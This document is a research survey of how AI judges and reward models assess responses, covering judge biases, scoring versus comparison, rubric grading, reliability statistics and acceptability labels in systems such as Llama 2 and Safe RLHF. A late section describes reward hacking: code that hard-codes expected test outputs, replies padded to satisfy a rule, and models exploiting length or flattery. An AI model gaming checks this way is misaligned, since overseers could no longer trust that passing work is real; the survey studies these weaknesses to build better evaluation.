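A judge may prefer an answer for a reason unrelated to the standard. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens with four open-weight AI judges. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, to be wordier or to flatter the user, and ran the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases when the judge compared the answers and in 9 per cent when it scored them separately.

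In a second test, the team used software to confirm that both answers followed the same three formatting instructions, and the prompt told the judge to assess only that. The right verdict was therefore a tie. The judge gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but when asked to compare them, it declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt allowed ties.

These results favour scoring, but a judge could do well on both tests by not reacting to the answers at all. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip in the first test and would be perfect in the second. Steady scores are a strength only if they still change when quality differs.

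An AI judge's scores sometimes disagree with its direct comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge gave identical scores to 67 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt. The top response nearly always tied with at least one other, so best-of-N selection mostly meant breaking ties. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare 7,000 pairs directly, it detected differences it had missed when scoring the responses separately, and its choices improved substantially. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases where the response with the lower score wins the comparison, and attributes them mainly to 5-point scales, on which answers of different quality get the same score.

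AI speech judges can give two clips the same score and still favour one when comparing them. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) audited six AI models that assess recorded or synthetic speech. One, SQ-LLM, gave identical scores to clips and to copies 6 decibels louder, but favoured the louder copies in comparisons. The other four judges that could compare clips also favoured the louder copies. Their average preference for the louder clip was 58 per cent, counting a tie as half a win. Another judge, UniSRM, gave 86 per cent of clips the same score after the researchers added a second of silence to each end, but in comparisons the padded version had a preference rate of only 7 per cent.

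The comparisons revealed preferences that didn't show in the scores, but some of these preferences were errors. Both the judges and human listeners favoured louder clips, though turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. The judges also chose wordier sentences over concise ones with the same meaning 71 per cent of the time, while human listeners were split almost evenly.

A judge deciding whether answers are acceptable can safely ignore many small differences between them, but it needs to notice the ones that make one answer acceptable and another unacceptable. For example, if only one of two answers about painkillers gives a safe dose, a judge that scores them equally because both are clear and polite is no use for this decision.

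### Forced choices between similar answers

A judge that has to choose between two almost equally good answers may not always choose the same one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, with 50 trials per pair. The answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6 per cent of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. For eight of the 29 tasks, the figure was above 20 per cent. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so some of this variation may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

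The same judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. A single comparison can therefore produce a clear winner even when the judge's average scores are almost equal. With a majority vote over repeated comparisons, 11 trials were enough, on average, to match the 50-trial verdict 95 per cent of the time. Repeated scores for one answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single 8 and a single 9 are weak evidence that the second answer is better.

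These unstable verdicts may do little harm to a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts occur mostly on close pairs, which matter least for recovering the overall order. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) provides supporting evidence from search. AI judges compared passages by their relevance to a query, and between 24 and 45 per cent of the verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the passages. Verdicts changed more often when the two passages were close in relevance, and the judges rarely chose the worse passage in both orders.

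Pass-or-fail decisions are most uncertain for responses near the standard, which are not necessarily the hardest to compare. Two dangerous replies can be so similar that a judge chooses between them at random, even though both are far below the standard. A judge might also reliably prefer a reply that barely passes to one that fails, yet find it hard to decide whether the preferred reply meets the standard.

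### Which anchor to compare with

Comparing every model with every other takes many comparisons, so many leaderboards compare each model with a single anchor model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the anchor on a benchmark of 750 prompts. They compared each ranking with one built from all pairs, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. The weakest models also made poor anchors. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

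OpenAI's o3, the strongest anchor, did badly because it won too often. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't show which of the others is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that distinguishing two models takes 617 informative prompts if one does better on 55 per cent of them. With o3 as the anchor, the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts.

An anchor for acceptability, such as a pharmacist's minimally adequate answer, can be useful even if every candidate reply is better than it, so that comparisons with it don't rank the replies. A developer who used a leaderboard's anchor as a pass mark would only be testing whether replies are better than a middling model's.

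Both uses also assume that preferences are consistent across pairs. *TrustJudge* reports cycles in which an AI judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If Y is the anchor, X passes and Z fails, although the judge prefers Z to X.

### Grading with a rubric

In some experiments, AI judges mark each answer against a written standard instead of comparing answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested whether this requires a powerful model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two of the cheaper current models, each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then marked all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6 per cent of the variation in marks, and differences between judges explained 0.2 per cent. More expensive models from the same two families gave almost the same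 marks.

Lin also included blank answer sheets and the official answers to check both ends of the scale. The blank sheets got zero in all 432 gradings. The official answers got at least 90 per cent of the marks in 285 of 288 gradings.

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin removed parts of it for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to agreement between the judges, which went from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means identical marks. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and marks rose by about 7 per cent of the full mark. Judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question that they could solve themselves.

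A cheap judge could therefore probably check a painkiller answer if the developer supplied the approved maximum dose. Otherwise, the judge would need to have that information already, as a human rater would. Lin used no human markers, so although the judges agreed with each other and recognised the official answers, the experiment doesn't show that an examiner would give the same marks. The judges also did poorly on essays, giving the six sets nearly the same marks under every version of the rubric.

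### Norms that the rubric leaves out

Human graders also apply conventions that are not written in any rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with human labels on nine sets of responses from seven public benchmarks. The judges included ordinary language models and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted verdicts without writing an explanation. On all seven sets with graded levels, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On six of those seven, Jev and all three main language models gave lower levels on average than people did.

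The gap was largest for essays by learners of English. People gave one of the top two levels, 4 or 5, in 36 per cent of judgements, but Jev and the language models did so in at most 4 per cent. If level 4 were the pass mark, people would give a pass more than a third of the time, and Jev and the models almost never. Rounding exaggerates the difference, because nearly half of the combined human ratings were halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

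Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the text that the judges received. They call this explanation exploratory, and the Decider's results don't fit it. In one setting, the Decider received the same text and matched the human labels on the essays 51.0 per cent of the time, about as often as individual raters matched the average of their colleagues (51.4 per cent).

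Adding more AI judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

A Thai experiment traced a disagreement in marking to a gap in the rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three bar examiners and 26 AI judges the same 15 essay answers, along with the question, the official marking rules and a model answer. In three of the essays, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules allow 0 or 1 mark out of 10 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to mark an answer that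 leaves out the decisive section.

One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. A pass takes roughly half marks, so whether such an answer passes depends on which standard is used. None of the 26 AI judges matched the strict examiner's scores, and 22 scored in or near the lenient range.

Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.77 for the three AI judges that the team studied most closely and 0.36 for the examiners. On the ten answers to the other two questions, it was 0.75 for both groups. The AI judges' higher agreement came from the question on which the rules gave no guidance, where they mostly settled on one of two defensible readings. Three essays and one strict examiner are too few to show how common this is or which reading is right. Still, a developer who chose a judge for its agreement with the average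 examiner would adopt the lenient reading without anyone having decided to.

### Why a judge can rank reliably but pass unreliably

Agreement statistics also differ in what they count as error. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, separates the variation in scores into parts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to ratings by people and AI judges. In the example, raters give 120 written requests by learners of English a score from 0 to 5 for appropriateness. Kishore simulated all the ratings, including the "human" ones, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about real raters.

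For the human ratings, the variation has three parts:

- Real differences between the responses have a variance of 0.871.
- Differences in severity between the raters have a variance of 0.145.
- Everything else has a variance of 0.391. This includes chance and the tendency of a particular rater to like a particular response.

A reliability coefficient is the share of the relevant variation that reflects real differences between responses. With one rater:

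relative reliability = 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69

absolute reliability = 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.145 + 0.391) = 0.62

A strict rater lowers every score by the same amount, which keeps the order the same but can push some scores below a fixed pass mark. The absolute coefficient therefore counts severity as error, while the relative coefficient leaves it out. Averaging three raters' scores divides both kinds of error by three and raises the relative coefficient to 0.87 and the absolute coefficient to 0.83.

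Suppose the pass mark is 3 and a response deserves 3.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, a rater of average severity passes it 68 per cent of the time. A rater who is one standard deviation stricter scores it 0.38 points lower and passes it only 45 per cent of the time. Both raters would rank it against other responses equally well, but only if the same rater scores all the responses being ranked. If each response goes to a different rater, severity affects the ranking too.

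Real AI judges differ widely in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 of them on public collections of student essays. On essays from Brazil's national exam, ENEM, the judges had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average marks of the strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a scale that runs to 1,000. Developers who choose a judge by correlation, as is common, would miss this difference, although it could decide most of the passes and failures near the bar. Subtracting a fixed amount from a lenient judge's marks wouldn't fully correct them, because severity also varied with the quality of the essay.

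Running the same judge again doesn't reveal its severity either. In Kishore's simulated AI ratings, repeated runs with one model and one prompt had a reliability of about 0.93. Once the calculation allowed for other suitable models and prompts, the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute decisions. Five runs with the same model and prompt raised the ranking figure only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. Kishore had also built in a bonus for longer answers, which none of these figures revealed. It showed up only in a separate check of the AI scores against human scores and answer length.

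Reliability coefficients also depend on the responses being judged. In Lin's experiment, agreement was only 0.466 on the questions without a published rubric, although the judges' marks for the same answer were about as close together as on most other questions. The coefficient was low because the judges gave all the answers similar marks, which left little real variation to detect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the verdicts of the AI judge Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors at all. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of responses and gave almost no information about the judge's accuracy.

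The share of correct pass/fail decisions depends on how many responses are close to the pass mark, so an absolute reliability of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62 per cent of decisions are right. With Kishore's figures for human raters and a pass mark of 3, a randomly chosen rater would pass a response that deserves 4.5 about 98 per cent of the time and one that deserves 3.1 about 55 per cent of the time.

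### What a model might learn from these verdicts

With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn the right order of two replies even if the judge makes random errors. If a judge would pick reply A over reply B 80 per cent of the time, but random errors reverse 13.6 per cent of its verdicts, A wins 72 per cent of the comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.9, but A stays ahead.

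A consistent preference for assertive answers doesn't average out in this way, and more comparisons would only teach it to the reward model more precisely. Its effect on the final model would depend on how often the sampled answers differed in assertiveness and how hard the developer trained against the reward. Tripathi and colleagues' flip rate of 35 per cent measures neither, since they rewrote the answers to expose the weakness.

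A judge's severity, by contrast, would cancel out in training on comparisons but would change the acceptability labels of responses near the bar. A model trained on those labels could learn a standard that is too strict or too lenient.

Of these experiments, the one by Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing the effect on a model. Besides choosing among 64 responses, they fine-tuned a model on selected responses and again found that the result depended on how they evaluated it. However, they measured success by wins over another model. A direct test would be to train one model on comparisons and another on acceptability labels from the same judges, then have experts count how many of each model's answers met a fixed standard.

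## Experiments on training reward models with acceptability labels

Since at least 2022, some developers have asked annotators for acceptability labels as well as comparisons, mostly to stop models from giving harmful or unsupported answers. Researchers usually test these labels by checking what a reward model learns from them. Less often, they count how many of the finished model's answers meet a standard.

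### Safety labels in Llama 2

Meta collected more than a million comparisons to train the chat versions of its language model Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and recorded how strongly they preferred it. When judging safety, they also recorded which responses were safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18 per cent of these pairs, both were safe in 47 per cent, and neither was safe in 35 per cent. A reward model trained only on the comparisons would have learned which response was better in each pair of unsafe responses, but not that both were unsafe.

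Meta excluded pairs in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed people would also find the safer response better. The percentages therefore don't show how often annotators preferred the unsafe response.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. To test the labels, it trained the safety model with and without an extra term that penalised it for confusing safe and unsafe responses:

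| | Comparisons only | Comparisons and safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Same, when only the preferred response is safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Same, when both are safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Same, when both are unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses that fall below a cutoff of 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Ranking accuracy rose by less than a point, while the share of unsafe responses below the cutoff rose by 17 points. Judged by ranking accuracy alone, the labels would have seemed to make little difference.

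Some of the 17 points may come from a shift in the scores. The cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of zero, and comparisons alone don't determine where zero falls, so the first model might have caught as many unsafe responses with a different cutoff. A model that lowered every score would also catch more unsafe responses, but it would flag more safe ones too, and the comparison between the models doesn't include a figure for safe responses below the cutoff. The labels clearly moved the zero point to a more useful place, but it is less clear how much they improved the model's ability to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

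In reinforcement learning, Meta then used the safety score as the reward if the prompt had been tagged as risky or if the response's safety score was below a threshold of 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test data, 89 per cent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore still earn a reward for being helpful.

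### Pairs with no valid response

A year later, a team at Nvidia collected similar information for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) but discarded it. Annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale and then compared them. They couldn't declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could indicate that neither response was valid. In addition to those votes, the team discarded the 10 per cent of tasks on which annotators disagreed most and the 22 per cent whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

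Under the guidelines for a successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators should choose the "neither" option if neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer, for example if both overstate a painkiller dose. They should use it only for egregious faults, and state a preference when both responses merely need improvement. Because this bar is so low, a developer who kept these votes would learn which prompts had produced two useless responses, but not which responses were good enough to release.

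Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also had ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so they could test the two formats against each other. They used RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and counted how often a reward model scored the better one higher. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 per cent, and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons, with extra weight on strong preferences, scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7, and a further adjustment of its weights raised this to 94.1.

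The comparisons captured preferences that the ratings missed, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of cases where two had the same helpfulness rating. Training on comparisons improved ranking, but the scores no longer followed a usable scale. The ratings-trained model's scores typically lay between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful. The final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65, even though its training started from the ratings-trained model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend ratings-trained models for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and say that comparison-trained models can filter only by relative score.

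### A cost model with a zero point

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of judgement in one formula. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. It used the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

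Write C(w) for the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and C(l) for the cost of the other. Let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training minimises:

loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) × C(w)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the costs. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. Suppose a pair consists of two overdoses, both labelled unsafe. If the model gives them costs of 2 and 1, the first term is 0.31 and the other two add up to 0.44. If it gives them costs of −1 and −2, the first term is still 0.31, but the other two add up to 3.44. Training therefore favours the first pair of costs, although both fit the comparison equally well.

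Dai and colleagues point out that each label works like a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. An unsafe response counts as more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe response as less harmful. An acceptability label is therefore mathematically a comparison with a fixed anchor, but the annotator's task is different. The crowdworkers applied the 14 categories, so nobody had to write the boundary response or show it to them.

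The team wanted to maximize the language model's helpfulness reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. This limit is like a section of an exam that candidates must pass separately, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for a harmful response. Guaranteeing this for every possible response is hard, so the team limited the average cost instead, which means harmless responses can offset a harmful one. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and the model meets the limit. A developer can require a lower average to leave a margin, but that still doesn't limit the cost of each response.

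During training, the language model maximises reward − λ × cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the model meets it. The team compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable weight did, according to GPT-4's comparisons.

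After three rounds of training, crowdworkers labelled 2.45 per cent of the model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B, the small model the team started from. Few of these experiments count answers against a fixed standard in this way. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the team also separated helpfulness from harmlessness, set a cost limit and added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

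Dai and colleagues tested the labels more directly in two further experiments. When they trained a model on a single overall preference per pair, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Harmlessness also improved much less when they replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. They conclude that the comparisons give the language model a direction in which to improve, while the labels indicate when it has improved enough. Both experiments used win rates judged by GPT-4, so they don't show how many more answers would have been harmful without the labels.

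*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison term forces the cost model to rate one of two harmless responses as more costly. It gives two examples of safe responses that the Safe RLHF cost model classed as unsafe, and proposes training on labels alone. Rating one response as more costly needn't cause such errors, since costs of −3 and −2 differ but both count as safe. The comparison term can cause errors if it outweighs the labels for responses with costs near zero, but two examples don't show how often this happens.

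Another follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), keeps zero as the dividing line and aims to meet the limit with a stated probability. That probability applies to the cost model's scores, so a language model that meets the limit can still recommend an overdose if the cost model scores that response below zero.

### Rejecting the best of 32 responses

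Rho and Lee, whose method lets raters reject every response, tested it on film reviews, with software in place of people.

1. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, on 10,000 positive reviews from the film site IMDb, so that it would learn to continue a review in a positive tone.
2. They gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each.
3. An existing sentiment classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was positive. They rescaled this to run from −1 to 1 and counted anything above zero as acceptable.
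4. To simulate a rater, they added random errors to the two scores and to a score of zero for rejecting both, then recorded whichever total was highest.
5. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

The simulated raters' choices were noisy. Under the choice formula, a rater shown only a continuation with the top score of 1 would still reject it 27 per cent of the time. The reward model had to learn the acceptability threshold from many such choices.

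Rho and Lee then ran best-of-N sampling on new prompts. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true score of the selected responses improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. They say they used 1,000 prompts, but the counts in their detailed results add up to 2,000. False acceptances at N = 32 would be 21 per cent of the first total or about 10 per cent of the second, but they roughly doubled in either case.

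Both trends can occur together because drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good response and also the chance of including a bad one that the reward model scores too highly. A false acceptance here is an unacceptable response that the reward model scored above zero. Since the average improved, the total number of unacceptable responses selected may well have fallen, even as a score above zero became a less reliable sign that a response was acceptable.

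To correct for this, Rho and Lee raised the bar as the number of samples grew. They first looked for hard prompts, sampling 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and applying a statistical test. With their settings, a prompt counted as hard if no more than one of its 150 responses scored above zero. They pooled the scores from these prompts, and for each N they chose a threshold t that satisfies:

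(share of pooled scores below t)^N = share of pooled scores below 0

Suppose 95 per cent of the pooled scores are below zero, so a single response to a hard prompt passes 5 per cent of the time. To keep the chance that at least one of 16 responses passes at 5 per cent, the threshold t has to exceed 99.7 per cent of the scores, because 0.997 to the 16th power is about 0.95. In the experiment, t was 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

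The system generated 16 responses and returned the best if it cleared the threshold. If not, it generated 16 more and checked the best of all 32 against the higher threshold. Rho and Lee also tried the same procedure with the bar fixed at zero:

| | Best of 32, bar at zero | Two batches of 16, raised bar | Two batches of 16, bar at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and passed | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
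| Unacceptable but passed | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Unacceptable and rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Acceptable but rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |

A system that always returned its highest-scoring response would have sent out all 387 unacceptable responses in the first column. Refusing responses that score below zero reduces that number to 210, and raising the threshold reduces it to 63. But the higher threshold also rejects another 474 acceptable responses, about three for each false acceptance it prevents. That would be a poor trade for film reviews but probably a good one for drug doses. With the threshold fixed at zero, the two-batch procedure cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but didn't reduce false acceptances.

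The experiment is a favourable test of the idea because the classifier that defined acceptability also supplied the scores behind the simulated choices, so the raters' bar matched the standard by design. Real raters may apply a different standard. The language model was also tiny, and the tone of a film review is easier to judge than medical accuracy. The results support the arithmetic of raising the bar, but they don't show how well a model would learn a standard from people's rejections.

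### When few responses are acceptable

A system needs to be able to reject its best response because all the responses it samples may be unacceptable. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's responses to a prompt are acceptable, and each response is an independent draw. The chance that all N fail is 0.95^N, which is 44 per cent for N = 16 and 19 per cent for N = 32. If only 1 per cent are acceptable, the chance for N = 16 rises to 85 per cent. Whenever all N responses fail, best-of-N returns a bad one, however accurate the reward model is. Training methods that compare the responses in a group with each other have the same shortage of good examples.

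Adding an acceptability threshold helps only if the reward model rarely passes bad responses. If 95 per cent of responses are bad and the model wrongly passes 10 per cent of those, independently of one another, a system that draws one response accepts a bad one 9.5 per cent of the time. With 16 draws, all the responses are bad in 44 per cent of cases, and at least one of them passes in 81 per cent of those cases. The system therefore accepts a bad response at least 36 per cent of the time, not counting cases in which a bad response outscores a good one.

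However, responses from one model often share mistakes, so the samples are seldom independent. Suppose a model always answers 5 per cent of prompts correctly and never answers the others correctly. Its average acceptance rate is 5 per cent, but all 16 samples fail for 95 per cent of prompts, and generating more makes no difference. A developer cannot tell from the average alone whether failures are concentrated on particular prompts, but can find out by having experts label several responses to each prompt.

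### Good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds three-level quality labels to comparisons. Its reward model assigns each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that the underlying language model gives to those digits. Training on a comparison raises the probability that the preferred response scores higher than the other. For example, if the preferred response is equally likely to score 7 or 8 and the other is certain to score 7, that probability is one half.

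Training on comparisons alone pushes winners' scores towards 9 and losers' towards 1, so a bad response that usually beats worse ones can get a high score. To prevent this, the researchers labelled responses good, normal or bad and trained the reward model to score good ones 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. An AI model labelled the general data, and people made simple corrections.

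The researchers trained models of four sizes with and without the labels. Adding the labels changed average accuracy on four ranking and selection benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 percentage points. On the benchmark with objectively right or wrong answers, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points at every size. The researchers suspect that errors in their AI-generated labels cancelled out gains on the other benchmarks.

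The labels made a larger difference to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On RewardBench, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points when the researchers grouped its scores into the three levels. Accuracy in that test, apparently at assigning the right level, rose from 81.0 to 90.9 per cent. The model's accuracy at picking the better response on the same benchmark fell slightly, from 91.3 to 88.9 per cent.

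Llama 2 showed the same pattern, which raises doubts about using ranking benchmarks to decide whether acceptability labels are worth collecting. If a label correctly moves the scores of both responses below the pass mark without changing their order, the benchmark result does not improve. If it also disturbs their order slightly, the result gets worse.

The researchers came closer to measuring acceptability in a role-playing test, where people had labelled the quality of the responses. For 500 questions with five to ten responses each, they checked whether the model's top choice was rated better than "bad". With a mixture of role-playing and general training data, the labels raised this share from 56.1 to 59.3 per cent, and accuracy on pairs from 74.4 to 75.8 per cent. With 500 questions, the standard error of the share is about two points, so the gain of 3.2 is only suggestive. About two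 in five top choices were still bad, and the model could not reject all the responses to a question. A benchmark for detecting the value of these labels would include prompts with no acceptable response, apply one cutoff to all prompts, and count both the bad responses that pass and the good ones that don't.

### Comparison-trained scores that worked as thresholds

The same work also contains evidence that labels aren't needed. The researchers had experts select 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. A model trained without quality labels still generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below it, likely because the underlying language model already associated a 9 with praise and a 1 with criticism, and training on comparisons didn't erase this. Adding labels moved the two groups' scores further apart. However, the test contained no borderline responses, which are harder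 to separate.

Meta reported a similar result in 2023. Three annotators rated responses from 1 to 7, and the average reward scores rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* concludes that developers can use the rewards to judge single responses, even though the reward models were trained on pairs of responses. The helpfulness model is better evidence for this because the safety model was also trained on safety labels. But a rising average doesn't show how many responses a given cutoff would misclassify, since responses with the same rating had a range of scores.

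DeepMind's GopherCite, an earlier system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), was trained to answer questions with quotations found through Google Search. It used its reward scores to decide when to decline a question. Raters judged 80 per cent of its answers to one set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported by the quotation. When it declined the third of questions on which its best answer had the lowest reward score, raters judged 90 per cent of the rest to meet that standard. On questions that asked for explanations, declining a third in the same way raised the figure from 67 to 80 per cent.

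These figures imply that, for every 100 factual questions, the system declined about 13 that it would have answered poorly and 20 that it would have answered well. The scores were therefore informative across questions, which comparisons within a single question don't guarantee.

GopherCite is weaker evidence for using comparisons alone than it first appears, because its reward model also learned from labels that marked each answer as plausible or not and supported or not. The score cutoff for declining to answer was relative, because the developers chose what share of questions to decline. If the system had become much better, declining a third of questions would have meant withholding mostly good answers. To set a minimum quality, the developers would have had to use rated answers to find the score at which, say, 90 per cent were good. Menick and colleagues also warn that a quotation can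 support a false claim, so an answer labelled plausible and supported could still be wrong.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) taught models to favour declining to answer without giving them any labels directly. The researchers paired each of 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with ten passages, which in half the cases included the one needed to answer it. Four language models then wrote answers. When the needed passage was missing, answers stating this were ranked above any that attempted the question.

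The researchers trained reward models on these pairs with DPO. One, based on the open-weight model Ministral-8B, initially ranked 59.3 per cent of test pairs correctly. Training on the legal pairs and a set of general ones raised this to only 66.0 per cent, partly because refusals were much shorter than answers and the scoring was sensitive to length. After the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, accuracy reached 84.9 per cent.

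Training on pairs can therefore teach a model to prefer declining over giving an unsupported answer. But these pairs were built from absolute labels. An AI judge had labelled each response on its own, recording whether it attempted an answer and whether the passages supported it, and a fixed rule had turned the labels into preferences. The refusals also marked the standard, since an answer that loses to a refusal falls below it. If two models attempted a question they couldn't answer from the passages, the pair counted as a tie and the team discarded it, much as Nvidia's team had discarded its "neither" votes.

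Franzone and colleagues tested only whether the reward models preferred the right response. They say they didn't test whether the trained models write better answers. A model may prefer a refusal when shown one but still not produce one itself.

### Rubrics and rules as rewards

A developer can also write down a standard and score each response against it during training, instead of learning the standard from labels. With a rubric-based reward, an AI judge applies a rubric, and the reward depends on how many criteria the response meets. With a rule-based reward, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the correct one or running tests on code. Unlike a comparison, either kind of reward can give every response in a group zero.

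In 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia asked nine models how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Eight answered two, and only a model the team had trained with reinforcement learning correctly answered three. A rater comparing any two of the wrong answers could have preferred one for its explanation or tone, while a one-line program that checked the count would have rejected all eight.

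A rule reliably detects only the property it tests. Suppose a developer rewards any reply about a painkiller that contains the approved maximum dose. A reply that lists several maximums, including the right one, would pass. Suppose also that 100 sampled replies include three correct ones and two such lists. If the developer retrains the model on the five that passed, two-fifths of the training examples will be lists. Similarly, code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs can pass every test without solving the problem. Once someone notices a trick like these, a stricter rule can block it.

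Rubrics can cover qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a warning is clear. But, as Lin's exam experiment suggests, a judge that doesn't have the correct answer may reward a wrong answer that sounds confident. If the developer simply adds up the points, a model can also learn to meet the easy criteria and skip an essential one.

Reward models that learn from comparisons have related weaknesses. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) write that such models mistake features like length, formatting and flattery for quality, and that language models then learn to exploit these features. Their remedy, Crome, uses a rubric to write better training pairs. A language model identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The original and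 rewritten answers form a pair in which the better one is known.

To teach the reward model to ignore everything else, the team also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, two answers about painkillers might be attached to a question about the French Revolution. Neither answer is relevant, so the longer or better formatted one gains no advantage.

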